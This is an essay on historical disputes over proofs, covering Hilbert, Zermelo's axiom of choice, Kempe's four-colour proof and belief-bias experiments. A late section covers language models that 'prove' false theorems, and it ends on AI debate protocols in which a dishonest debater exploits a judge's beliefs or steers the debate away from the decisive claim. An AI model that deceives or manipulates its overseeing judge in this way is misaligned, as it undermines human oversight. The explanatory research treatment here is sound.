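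A critic can reject this argument and still prove that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Rodion Kuzmin's work of 1930 implies that √2 raised to the power √2 is irrational, and raising that number to the power √2 gives 2. A much easier example is √2 raised to the power log₂ 9, which equals 3. The exponent is irrational because if it were a fraction p/q, then 2^p would equal 9^q, and an even number would equal an odd one. David Hilbert had no constructive proof to substitute when he announced his theorem on invariants in 1888.

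### Hilbert and Gordan

An invariant of a formula such as ax² + 2bxy + cy² is an expression in its coefficients that keeps its value when one changes the variables in certain ways. For example, replacing x by x + y changes b to a + b and c to a + 2b + c, but b² − ac stays the same. All the other invariants of this formula are polynomials in b² − ac. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that every such formula in two variables, whatever its degree, has a finite list of invariants from which one can build all the others by adding and multiplying. His proof was a method for calculating the list, but nobody had managed to extend the calculations to all formulas in three or more variables.

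Hilbert proved that a finite list exists for any number of variables. His main tool, which he published in full in 1890, is now called the basis theorem. The theorem is that any collection of polynomials in a fixed number of variables, even an infinite one, contains finitely many polynomials f₁, …, fₙ such that every polynomial in the collection equals A₁f₁ + … + Aₙfₙ for some polynomials A₁, …, Aₙ.

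The simplest interesting case, in which every member of the collection is a product of powers of x and y, shows how the proof can succeed without calculation. Suppose that x³y² is in the collection. Any member that is not a multiple of it has a power of x below 3 or a power of y below 2. That member therefore belongs to at least one of five families, in which the power of x is 0, 1 or 2, or the power of y is 0 or 1. Within each family that has members in the collection, the member with the lowest power of the other variable divides all the rest. So every member of the collection is a multiple of one of at most six products.

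To write down these products, we would have to know which families have members in the collection, and the proof gives no way to find out. Suppose the collection contains x³y² and every yⁿ with n > 1 for which 2n is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody in 1890 could prove or refute, is that no such n exists. The list consists of x³y² alone unless the conjecture is false, in which case it needs a second product.

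Gordan is famous for responding, "This is not Mathematics, it is Theology!" *mathematics versus theology*, a message to an email list on the foundations of mathematics, repeats the usual story that he meant Hilbert's first proof. But Corfield (2007), in *Algebra 1 versus Algebra 2*, reports that the philosopher Colin McLarty has debunked the picture of Gordan as a reactionary. The earliest known record of the remark dates from about 25 years after the event, by which time Gordan had died, and he may have meant it as a joke or even as praise.

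Gordan's actions at the time suggest a more ordinary disagreement. As a referee for Hilbert's 1890 paper, he complained that the reasoning was incomplete, which is an objection to the steps of the proof. In 1893 Hilbert found a way to calculate the invariants in principle, and in 1899 Gordan published his own, simpler proof of the basis theorem, using products of powers like those above. Gordan valued calculation, but he is a poor example of someone who rejected non-constructive proof.

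### Zermelo's proof of 1904

The axiom of choice provoked a much better documented dispute. It began with a question Cantor had left open, whether every set has a well-ordering. A well-ordering is an arrangement in which every nonempty selection of members has a first member. The whole numbers are well-ordered by size. The positive fractions are not, since there is no smallest one, but they can be well-ordered by listing them differently. In 1883 Cantor claimed that every set has a well-ordering and called this a "law of thought". He needed it to be sure that any two infinite sets can be compared in size. But nobody could find a well-ordering of the real numbers, and in August 1904 the Hungarian mathematician Julius König announced a proof that there is none. By one account, Ernst Zermelo found the mistake in König's proof within a day. Less than two months later, Zermelo had a proof that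 every set has a well-ordering.

Cantor had tried to well-order a set by choosing one member, then another, and so on until none were left. Zermelo later objected that Cantor was imagining someone making choices in time and somehow continuing after infinitely many of them. Zermelo's own proof assumes that all the choices are available at once, through a choice function γ that assigns to every nonempty subset of a set M one of that subset's members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo's Axiomatization of Set Theory* sets out the proof step by step.

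If M = {a, b, c} and γ picks b from M, then b comes first. If γ then picks c from the remaining set {a, c}, c comes second and only a is left, so the order is b, c, a.

With an infinite set we would never finish removing members one at a time, so Zermelo considered all the partial results together. He called a well-ordered subset of M a γ-set if each member m is the one that γ picks from what remains of M after we remove everything before m. In the example, the nonempty γ-sets are {b}, {b, c} and {b, c, a}, in the order written. Given any two γ-sets, one is a beginning of the other. Up to the first place where they might differ, they have used the same members, so the same subset remains and γ picks the same next member for both.

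We can therefore combine all the γ-sets into one, L, which contains all the others. If L left out part of M, we could take the member that γ picks from that part and add it to the end of L. The result would be a γ-set larger than L, which is impossible. So L contains all of M, and M is well-ordered.

The proof assumes that γ exists. A set of three members has seven nonempty subsets and therefore 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24 choice functions. Zermelo argued that for any set M the number of choice functions is also a product of nonzero numbers, and so is "certainly different from 0". We can prove this for finite sets, but for infinite sets it only restates the assumption. Bertrand Russell had met the same claim in the arithmetic of infinite numbers and had tried for a long time to prove it. He illustrated the difficulty with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. We can choose one shoe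 from each pair by always taking the left one, but no such rule works for socks.

The theorem also implies the assumption, because once M is well-ordered, γ can pick the first member of each subset. Anyone who accepts the other steps must therefore accept both or reject both. Hartogs showed in *On the Problem of Well-Ordering* that both follow even from the assumption that any two sets can be compared in size.

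### The letters of 1905

Émile Borel, a leading French expert on sets and functions, replied that Zermelo had only shown the problem of well-ordering a set to be equivalent to that of picking a member from each of its subsets. Borel wanted a solution to the second problem to provide at least a theoretical way to determine which member to pick. Jacques Hadamard wrote to him to disagree, and René Baire and Henri Lebesgue joined the discussion. The French Mathematical Society published their correspondence as *Cinq lettres sur la théorie des ensembles* (Hadamard, 1905).

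Lebesgue agreed with Borel that Zermelo had shown, very ingeniously, how to well-order a set whenever one can choose an element from each of its nonempty subsets. He also noted that Zermelo had reduced all the difficulties of the older argument to a single one at the start of the proof, but he thought it might be very great. For him, the dispute came down to whether one can prove that a mathematical object exists without defining it. He answered no, adding that this was a matter of convention. Hadamard thought such a proof was possible. He admitted that Zermelo gave no way of carrying out the choices and that perhaps nobody ever would, but he regarded this as a fact about human minds and not about sets.

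Baire went further than Borel. He denied that being given a set means being given all its subsets, so he thought it meaningless to choose a member from each subset. He accepted that Zermelo's assumption was free of contradiction, but he thought the proof showed only that imagining every set to be well-ordered leads to no contradiction.

Lebesgue also asked, in a question Borel passed on to Hadamard, how Zermelo could be sure that he was talking about the same choice function throughout his proof if nothing singled one out. Hadamard had already given the best answer. Mathematicians often prove that exactly one number satisfies a condition and then write "let y be this number". He saw no reason why they could not do the same when infinitely many numbers satisfy it, letting y be any one of them.

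Hadamard also pointed out that his opponents' standard would make every infinite set countable. If we admit only functions that someone can describe in a finite number of words, for example, there are only countably many functions, because there are only countably many such descriptions. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to keep Cantor's larger infinities. Borel answered that he used arguments that rely on such infinities without much faith in their intrinsic value. He compared them to theories in mathematical physics, which can lead us to new phenomena that we must then verify.

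None of the critics claimed to have avoided non-constructive reasoning entirely. Lebesgue recalled that in his thesis he had proved that sets of a certain kind exist, while doubting that anybody could ever name one. Borel admitted that two notes in his latest book constantly used the type of argument he was criticising, though he had many scruples about it. Hadamard concluded that the two sides had different conceptions of mathematics, and predicted that they would hold their positions for ever.

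### Zermelo's reply

Zermelo answered his critics in 1908 with a new proof and seventeen pages of discussion. He also restated the principle without mentioning choices. In this version, if we divide a set into non-empty, non-overlapping parts, some subset contains exactly one member from each part. He conceded that he could not prove this, but he argued that every proof starts from unproved principles, and that his opponents had neither found a counterexample to this one nor derived a contradiction from it.

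Zermelo claimed in 1904 that mathematicians apply the axiom of choice everywhere without hesitation, and he later listed seven problems that he thought nobody could solve without it. According to *Set Theory Jottings 5. Zermelo to the Rescue! (Part 1)* (2025), he found unstated uses of it in theorems that nobody had disputed, and logicians have since generally confirmed that these theorems depend on some form of choice. For example, Cantor's proof that every infinite set has a countably infinite subset removes members one after another "according to some rule" without giving a rule.

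Russell criticised the axiom of choice after using it without realising. In 1901 he proved a theorem about two collections, each made up of sets that do not overlap. If each set in one collection can be paired with a set of the same size in the other, with none left over, then the sets in both collections have equally many members in total. Two sets of the same size usually have many one-to-one correspondences between them, and he later realised that his proof required choosing one for each pair of sets. He then said that the axiom "may be true, but I know of no reason for believing it".

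Zermelo's list gives anyone who wants to keep the theorems a reason to accept the principle. It gave Lebesgue no such reason, because he had already written in 1905 that he did not regard the theorem about countable subsets as proved.

Other critics objected to how Zermelo had formed L. Henri Poincaré argued that L is itself one of the γ-sets used to define it, so the definition is circular. Zermelo replied that a definition picks out something that already exists, and that standard proofs in analysis define maximum values in the same way. Felix Bernstein and Arthur Schoenflies worried that adding a member to the end of L resembled the step that leads to contradiction in the set of all ordinals. Zermelo's principles do rule out that set, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his dismissal of the worry was unfair because he had not stated those principles clearly in 1904.

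### Brouwer and the excluded middle

L. E. J. Brouwer dismissed the well-ordering theorem in his 1907 doctoral thesis (Martin-Löf, 2006, *100 years of Zermelo's axiom of choice*). The following year he questioned the law of excluded middle, the rule of logic that every statement is either true or false. Zermelo's French critics had not challenged this rule.

Brouwer accepted the law of excluded middle where we can check every case. For example, we can check whether each of the 499 even numbers from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes. But we can't confirm Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is such a sum, by checking them all, because the search would never end. For Brouwer, a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it by a construction, and to assert "A or B" we need a way to prove one of the two. On this understanding, to assert the law in general is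 to claim that we have a method for settling every mathematical question, and there is no reason to believe that.

Brouwer and other intuitionists do not use the law as a premise where nobody has shown how to decide the question. This position is coherent because Brouwer did not claim that the law is false of any particular statement. That claim would contradict itself. If "A or not A" were impossible, then A would be impossible, so "not A" would hold, and therefore "A or not A" would hold too.

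They can also state exactly what a non-constructive proof establishes. In the argument about √2 raised to the power √2, an intuitionist agrees that supposing there is no example leads to a contradiction, but regards this as weaker than having an example. In 1933 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that every theorem of ordinary arithmetic can be translated in a similar way into a statement that intuitionists can prove. So intuitionists can follow the classical proofs and draw a weaker conclusion from them. The translation also shows that any contradiction in ordinary arithmetic would lead to one in intuitionistic arithmetic, so Brouwer's restrictions do not make arithmetic any safer.

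The axiom of choice implies the law of excluded middle, as Radu Diaconescu proved in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives a version of the argument that needs only the numbers 0 and 1. Let A be any statement. Let U be the set that contains 0, and also 1 if A is true. Let V be the set that contains 1, and also 0 if A is true. Suppose a choice function picks one number from U and one from V. If it picks 0 from both, then V contains 0, so A is true. If it picks 1 from both, then U contains 1, so A is true. If it picks different numbers, A cannot be true, because U and V would then be the same set, from which the function picks only one number. So A is either true or false, and we have learned this without investigating A.

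Yet Errett Bishop, who also rejected the law of excluded middle, held that a form of choice is obviously correct. If "each of these sets has a member" means that we have a method for finding a member of each, then the method already makes the choices. Martin-Löf explains that Zermelo's axiom also requires the choice to depend only on which members a set has, not on how we describe it. A method may give 0 for U and 1 for V because their descriptions differ, even if U and V are the same set.

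### Two balls from one

In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, without stretching, into two solid balls of the original size.

Their proof uses two rotations, a and b, chosen so that no sequence of a, b and their reverses brings every point back to where it started unless some rotation comes next to its own reverse and cancels it. We write each sequence as a word, with the rotation we perform last at the left end, and remove any pairs that cancel. If we take all the words that begin with the reverse of a and perform a after each, the two rotations cancel, leaving every word that does not begin with a. Adding the words that do begin with a gives us all the words. In the same way, we can get all the words again from those that begin with b or its reverse, so four separate groups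 of words produce two copies of the whole collection.

To apply this to a sphere, put two points in the same family if some word moves one to the other. Choose a starting point in every family, and sort the other points by the first letter of the word that moves the starting point to them. Rotating the resulting pieces then has the same effect as adding a letter to the words. (Points on the axes of rotation need separate treatment, and extending the pieces inwards turns the sphere into a ball.) There are uncountably many families and no rule for choosing the starting points, so the proof needs the axiom of choice.

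The theorem does not contradict any fact about volume, because the proof uses pieces too scattered to have a volume. It also does not apply to a real ball, which is made of atoms. But a critic can reasonably count it as evidence against the axiom, since few people would have accepted the conclusion on any other grounds.

Rejecting the axiom has strange consequences too. In 1970 Robert Solovay described a model of set theory in which the axiom fails and every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. In that model, one can divide the real numbers into more non-overlapping parts than there are real numbers. Long before, the English mathematician G. H. Hardy had said of the axiom that "the more one thinks of it the more paradoxical the contrary seems".

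### What Gödel and Cohen proved

Gödel proved in 1938 that if the other standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when we add the axiom of choice. He built a model in stages, adding at each stage only the sets definable from those already there. We can order the definitions, which also orders the sets. A choice function can then pick the first member of each set, so the axiom is true in the model. If adding the axiom led to a contradiction, the other axioms would therefore already be inconsistent.

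In 1963 the American mathematician Paul Cohen proved that the other axioms also remain consistent when we add the denial of choice. Part of his method goes back to Abraham Fraenkel, who in 1922 had studied a set theory that includes objects without members, called atoms. We can arrange infinitely many atoms in pairs, like Russell's socks, and keep only the sets that depend on finitely many atoms, meaning that swapping the partners in any other pair leaves the set unchanged. If a choice function picked one atom from each pair, it would depend on only finitely many atoms, so some pair would contain none of them. Swapping the partners in that pair should leave the function unchanged, but it would make the function pick the other atom. The resulting model therefore contains no such function. Cohen got a similar result with sets of real numbers in place of atoms.

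The other axioms therefore neither prove nor refute the axiom of choice, just as Euclid's other assumptions neither prove nor refute the parallel postulate. Zermelo had made this comparison in 1908, when he wrote that banning his principle because it is unprovable would be like banning the theory of parallels. But we can ask which geometry fits measurements of physical space, whereas no measurement could show whether every collection of sets has a choice function.

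Gödel's proof settled the soundness of the axiom of choice only for people who worried about contradiction, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes that it put the question to rest. Baire had granted in 1905 that the assumption was not contradictory, but he still denied that it showed anything to exist. The mathematician Schechter thinks that accepting or rejecting the axiom means choosing which of several possible mathematical universes to work in. Someone who believes there is only one universe of sets must instead hold that the axiom is either true or false there, and that the other axioms are too weak to determine which.

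Most mathematicians had decided for other reasons. Martin-Löf attributes the axiom's acceptance mainly to its early use in topology, algebra and functional analysis. He says it was part of the standard curriculum by the end of the 1930s, about 25 years before Cohen's proof.

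## How belief in a conclusion affects the checking of its proof

In the disputes over imaginary numbers, geometry, infinite sets and the axiom of choice, some mathematicians resisted results that are now accepted. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a faulty proof because they already believe its conclusion, as with the gaps in Euclid's *Elements*. Experts accepted two faulty nineteenth-century proofs for this reason, one in geometry and one about colouring maps.

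### Carton's hexagon

In 1869 Joseph Bertrand, one of the leading mathematicians in Paris, defended Carton's proof of the parallel postulate before the French Academy of Sciences. Beltrami had published his model the year before.

Hoüel, Lobachevsky's French translator, explained the mistake in *Note sur l'impossibilité de démontrer par une construction plane le principe* (1870). If the postulate is false, a polygon's area, like a triangle's, is proportional to the amount by which its angles fall short of their Euclidean total. For a hexagon that total is 720°, so its area has a fixed upper limit. Carton's proof needed a hexagon that could hold any number of equal triangles. But if the angles of each triangle fall short of 180° by, for example, 1°, fewer than 720 of them fit inside any hexagon. Adding more makes the outline of the figure cross itself, and the proof no longer applies.

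Carton had therefore assumed the postulate while trying to prove it, like many before him. Hoüel blamed a mistake of method. Someone who argues by contradiction has to accept every consequence of the hypothesis they want to refute. If they forget one and use a familiar fact instead, the contradiction they reach may come from that fact. This mistake is easy to make when the hypothesis seems absurd, because a reader who is sure that space is Euclidean will not notice when the proof uses a Euclidean fact. Diagrams make it easier still. In an 1878 report printed at the front of De Tilly's *Essai sur les principes fondamentaux de la géométrie et de la mécanique*, Hoüel called the figure a permanent cause of error, because geometers are tempted to treat what they see in it as proved.

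Hoüel also had a prior belief about the postulate. According to Plantade's *La conception houëllienne de l'enseignement de la géométrie dans le secondaire*, he had already stated in 1863 that it is independent of the other axioms, citing a series of attempted proofs from 1807 to 1859. Nobody then had a model to show that he was right. By 1870 he could use Beltrami's work to predict, before reading a new plane proof, that it would contain an error, and to find the error by looking for the first step that is false on Beltrami's surfaces. Hoüel checked Carton's proof better than Bertrand did because he believed the opposite conclusion, but he also had a better reason for his belief.

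Belief in Euclid may not fully explain Bertrand's mistake. Volkert, in *Géométrie non-euclidienne*, writes that French mathematicians of the time cared mostly about analysis and took little interest in the foundations of geometry. Hoüel worked in Bordeaux, did not belong to the Academy, and had little authority in Paris. Bertrand might have accepted the proof simply because he did not know the work that ruled it out.

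### Kempe's colour swaps

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a flaw in it in 1890.

Kempe's idea was to colour a map one country at a time. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Remove it, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and put it back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. Otherwise, we have to recolour some neighbours to free a colour for it.

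The proof first deals with a country that has four neighbours, and this part is correct. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow in order around the country. Consider all the countries that we can reach from the red neighbour by crossing only red and green countries. Mathematicians now call such a group a Kempe chain. If the chain does not include the green neighbour, we can exchange red and green throughout it. The red neighbour becomes green, no two adjacent countries get the same colour, and red is free for the country in the middle. If the chain includes the green neighbour, it forms a ring with the country in the middle, and this ring separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. We can then exchange blue and yellow in the chain that starts from the blue neighbour, which frees blue.

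With five neighbours, one colour appears twice, say in the order red, blue, green, yellow, blue. If no red-green chain joins the red and green neighbours, or no red-yellow chain joins the red and yellow ones, a single exchange frees red as before. Otherwise both chains exist and form two rings. The red-green ring separates the first blue neighbour from the yellow one, so we can make the first blue neighbour yellow. The red-yellow ring separates the second blue neighbour from the green one, so we can make the second blue neighbour green. Kempe did both and concluded that blue was free.

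Each exchange is allowed on its own, but doing both may not be. The rings can cross at a red country away from the five neighbours, and a yellow country in the first chain can then be next to a green country in the second. The first exchange turns the yellow country blue and the second turns the green country blue, so two adjacent countries end up the same colour. The university course notes *The Four-Colour Theorem* locate the error in this conflict. Kempe's diagrams were fairly simple, which may have helped hide the error.

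Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's procedure fails. This did not refute the theorem, because the map can be coloured with four colours in another way. Unlike in the Carton case, a sceptic could not have found the mistake by testing the conclusion. Drawing maps would have produced no counterexample, because the theorem is true. The only way to find the mistake was to test the method on a complicated enough map, and people who already believed the theorem had little reason to do that.

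The rest of the proof was valuable. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours suffice for every map, because with five colours a single exchange is always enough for a country with five neighbours. According to MacTutor's *Image of Alfred Kempe*, the false proof is still the basis of the computer-aided proof found about a century later. Those who trusted Kempe in the 1880s were mistaken in thinking he had proved the theorem, but they were right that it was true and right about much of his approach.

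### Gödel's unwelcome theorem

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem did not meet long resistance, even though its conclusion was unwelcome, which suggests that people do not judge proofs mainly by whether they like the conclusions. David Hilbert wanted to put mathematics on a formal basis and prove that basis consistent, and he was confident that every mathematical problem has a solution. Gödel's 1931 paper showed that if a consistent theory contains basic arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms, then the theory can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statement. A second theorem in the paper states that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency.

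Gödel gave a number to every formula and every proof, so the claim that a certain string of symbols is a proof of a certain formula becomes a claim about whole numbers, which anyone can settle by calculation. He used this to construct a sentence G that is true exactly if the theory contains no proof of G. If the theory proved G, a calculation would confirm the proof, so the theory would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove G. Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency to show that the theory cannot refute G either, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

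Gödel first mentioned his incompleteness result at a meeting in Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann, who had been working on Hilbert's programme, understood it almost at once. By November he had derived the second incompleteness theorem himself and written to Gödel, who already had it. Hilbert is said to have been angry at first, but in 1939 his textbook with Paul Bernays included a detailed proof of the second theorem.

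Ernst Zermelo, the best-known critic, wrote to Gödel in September 1931 that the proof contained a gap. In Zermelo's version of the argument, the crucial sentence is about truth instead of provability. That sentence is true exactly if it is not true, which is a contradiction, and Zermelo thought that Gödel's reasoning must have the same defect. Gödel answered in a long letter that truth and provability behave differently. The theory can express "G has a proof", because checking a proof is a calculation, but Zermelo's contradiction proves that it cannot express "G is true".

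Zermelo also objected that restricting mathematics to finite formulas and proofs was a prejudice, which this answer did not address. He wanted to allow infinitely long proofs, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. The Swiss mathematician Paul Finsler similarly complained that Gödel had dealt only with formal systems, which are narrower than mathematical thought. Both men could accept every line of the proof and still deny that it revealed a limit of mathematics. A few philosophers in the 1930s did claim to have found a contradiction in the proof itself, but they persuaded hardly any logicians.

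Gödel's proof was accepted quickly partly because it assumed so little. Its main steps are calculations with whole numbers, which Kronecker could have followed without accepting a completed infinite set. Hilbert's supporters had already agreed to use this kind of reasoning when they studied formal theories. So a disappointed reader had no convenient premise to reject, whereas Cantor's opponents could reject infinite sets and Zermelo's could reject the axiom of choice. But only a small group of specialists accepted Gödel's result early, and many other mathematicians ignored it for years because it did not affect their work.

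### What a list of resisted truths leaves out

Historians remember the cases of Cantor and Lobachevsky because the critics turned out to be wrong, or at least in the minority. The two cases therefore don't show that experts usually resist surprising proofs, or that resistance is a sign of prejudice.

Books about great ideas that met resistance can mislead readers about how often resistance is justified. Suppose, as an invented example, that mathematicians meet 1,000 surprising arguments, of which 100 are sound. They resist 10 of the sound ones and 810 of the 900 unsound ones. Their resistance is justified in 810 of 820 cases, or almost 99% of the time. But such a book would include only the other 10 cases, in which the critics were wrong.

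Studying only correct proofs that met resistance leaves out two kinds of cases. One is surprising arguments that were rightly rejected, such as the refutations of Cantor that Wilfrid Hodges turned down as an editor and the attempts to square the circle that academies stopped reading in the eighteenth century. The other is surprising results that specialists accepted quickly, such as Gödel's theorem.

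Lists of faulty proofs include only mistakes that somebody noticed. Heawood found Kempe's error after eleven years. If he had not looked, people might have gone on much longer counting Kempe's paper as a sound proof that readers rightly believed. We therefore cannot use the historical record to measure how often belief leads readers to accept bad proofs or reject good ones. Measuring that requires deciding in advance which arguments are valid and which conclusions are believable, then giving readers both valid and invalid arguments for each kind of conclusion.

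### The belief-bias experiment

In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), the British psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave students syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about how categories overlap. They told the students to assume that the premises were true and to decide whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Half the arguments were valid, and both the valid and the invalid arguments included some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. The table gives an example of each kind and the percentage of that kind that the students accepted across the experiments.

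| Argument | Conclusion | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | No police dogs are vicious. Some highly trained dogs are vicious. So some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. | 89% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | No nutritional things are inexpensive. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. | 56% |
| Invalid | Believable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 71% |
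| Invalid | Unbelievable | No millionaires are hard workers. Some rich people are hard workers. So some millionaires are not rich people. | 10% |

Most students accepted the cigarette argument, which is invalid because its premises allow for a world in which every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette. Averaged over the rows, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability by 47, so belief had more influence than logic even though the students were told to ignore their beliefs. They accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often (71%) than they rejected valid arguments with unbelievable ones (44%). If mathematicians are similar, errors like Bertrand's should worry us at least as much as resistance to Cantor.

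Students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable but by only 18 when it was believable. One explanation that Evans and his colleagues considered, called selective scrutiny, is that people accept a believable conclusion without much thought and examine the argument only when they dislike its conclusion. This matches a common complaint about referees.

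### Does belief change the reasoning or only the answer?

Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit challenged this explanation in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs* (2010). They proposed that people examine all the arguments equally well but need less convincing to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion.

The idea comes from research on how people detect faint signals. Suppose each argument gives a reader some impression of strength, which is stronger on average for valid arguments. The reader accepts an argument as valid when the impression passes a threshold. A believable conclusion might lower the threshold without changing the impressions. The gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments can then shrink even though the reader is no worse at telling them apart. With a very low threshold, the reader would accept nearly everything, and the gap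 would almost disappear.

The four percentages from 1983 fit both explanations. If impressions of valid and invalid arguments follow bell curves of equal width, the figures imply that students discriminated about twice as well when the conclusions were unbelievable. But if impressions of valid arguments vary about 1.7 times as much as impressions of invalid ones, a single pair of bell curves reproduces all four percentages, with a higher threshold for unbelievable conclusions than for believable ones. Choosing between the explanations therefore requires an assumption about variation that yes-or-no answers do not test.

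Dube and his colleagues therefore also asked people how confident they were. Confidence ratings show how the two acceptance rates change together as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, so they can be used to check the assumption about variation. Dube's team found that belief moved the threshold and had no clear effect on how well people told the arguments apart. Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that other models, in which belief does affect reasoning, could also explain such data.

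Later experiments suggested that both sides may have been right about different people. Dries Trippas, Simon Handley and Michael Verde reported in 2013 that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. The effect on accuracy disappeared when people had to answer quickly, and among people who scored low on a test of cognitive ability. On this evidence, examining unwelcome arguments more closely takes time and skill, and people who lack either just give a biased answer. The dispute is not over, however. In 2019 Rachel Stephens, John Dunn and Brett Hayes used a more elaborate model to defend again the view that belief changes only the response.

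The two explanations call for different remedies. If belief only shifts the reader's threshold for accepting an argument, the reader has still noticed the difference between good and bad arguments, and asking them to rank several arguments instead of accepting or rejecting each one can reveal it. If belief prevents the reader from examining an argument at all, changing the question afterwards won't reveal its flaws, because the reader never saw them.

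### How mathematicians judge proofs

Studies of students judging syllogisms about cigarettes are weak evidence about how professional mathematicians read proofs. Experiments with mathematicians have studied related questions, such as whether they agree on which proofs are valid and what besides belief in the conclusion influences their judgments.

In three experiments, Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos asked undergraduates and research mathematicians to rate how persuasive they found mathematical arguments (*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, 2009). Some readers were told that an argument was by a famous mathematician, while others saw the same text without a name. In some cases both students and researchers found the argument more persuasive with the name. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos concluded that authority matters only when readers are unsure of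 an argument's status. A name is reasonable evidence in that situation, since experts make fewer mistakes than other people, but it would have been a poor guide in the Carton affair, where the famous mathematician was Bertrand.

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos joined Keith Weber and Lara Alcock to study disagreement in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013). They asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus proof was valid. Its conclusion is a standard fact, that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm of x. The usual rule for powers gives the integral of x^k as

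(x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1) + a constant,

which makes no sense when k = −1, because it requires dividing by zero. The proof lets k approach −1 and shows that the fraction approaches log x. One can check this with numbers. For x = 2 and k = −0.99 the fraction is about 0.6956, and log 2 is about 0.6931. But the proof does not justify the assumption that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. That is true here and false in some other cases.

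About a quarter of the mathematicians judged the proof valid, and the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers showed them a gap that others had given as a reason for rejecting it. They thought a proof at this level could leave that gap for the reader to fill. Everyone in the study knew that the theorem was true, so the disagreement was about how much a proof has to spell out. This result is strong evidence that mathematicians who check a short proof carefully do not always reach the same verdict, although it comes from a single proof that the researchers chose because it was likely to divide people.

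A reader can also accept a proof and remain unsure of the theorem. For *The Relationship Between Proof and Certainty in Mathematical Practice* (2022), Weber, Mejía-Ramos and Tyler Volpe interviewed 16 advanced doctoral students in mathematics. They showed the students several kinds of evidence for a claim, including a proof, and asked after each how convinced they were. Some students still had doubts after reading the proof, and used numerical examples to reduce them. This is sensible, because a reader who finds no mistake may have missed one. With 16 students and one claim, the study cannot show how common such doubts are, but Cantor had the same kind of doubt when he asked Dedekind to check his pairing of the square with the line.

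### Language models and false theorems

Language models can make both kinds of mistake. In *Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models syllogisms and other logic problems. The models, like people, did better when the logical answer agreed with common beliefs. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

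Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev ran a test closer to mathematical practice in *BrokenMath* (2025). They altered problems from advanced 2025 competitions so that the statements to be proved were false but plausible, then asked models for proofs. GPT-5, the best performer, produced a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, and competition problems differ from research mathematics.

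A model that fails this test may not have believed the false theorem beforehand. When a competition problem asks for a proof, one almost always exists, so the request is evidence that the statement is true. Human students would probably be misled too, since a teacher who sets an exercise has normally checked that it can be done. The syllogism experiments avoided this problem by having participants judge whether a conclusion followed, without suggesting that it did.

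## Where debate protocols rely on the judge's agreement

When two AI systems debate, the one that convinces the judge wins, so a debater can benefit from the judge's mistaken beliefs as well as the correct ones. Irving and colleagues hoped to limit this by reducing a long argument to a claim small enough that the judge would rarely get it wrong. Researchers have since found ways for a dishonest debater to keep the debate from reaching the right small claim, and have changed the rules to prevent this. These changes do little for an honest debater who reaches the right claim if the judge then rejects it.

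### How a debate reaches a single claim

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many prime numbers there are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She then has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. If she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15, Bob points to the upper half, which contains only two. She has to split that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a part where her number is wrong. After four splits, she is defending the claim that a single number, such as 15, is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

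Irving and colleagues use this example for much larger ranges. Each split halves the range, so about 40 splits are enough for a trillion numbers. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. The whole argument is a tree of subclaims, and the debate follows one path to a leaf. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose well. If Bob picked the wrong half, the judge would accept Alice's false total.

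They support the idea with a theorem about computation. Let H be the judge, treated as a procedure that answers yes or no to a question q in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of q. If one debater supplies evidence x, the judge can confirm any answer for which some x makes H(q, x) a yes. If an opponent may reply with y, the debater needs an x that survives every possible y. Further rounds add further moves and replies, so a long debate can settle statements of the form

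there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) is yes.

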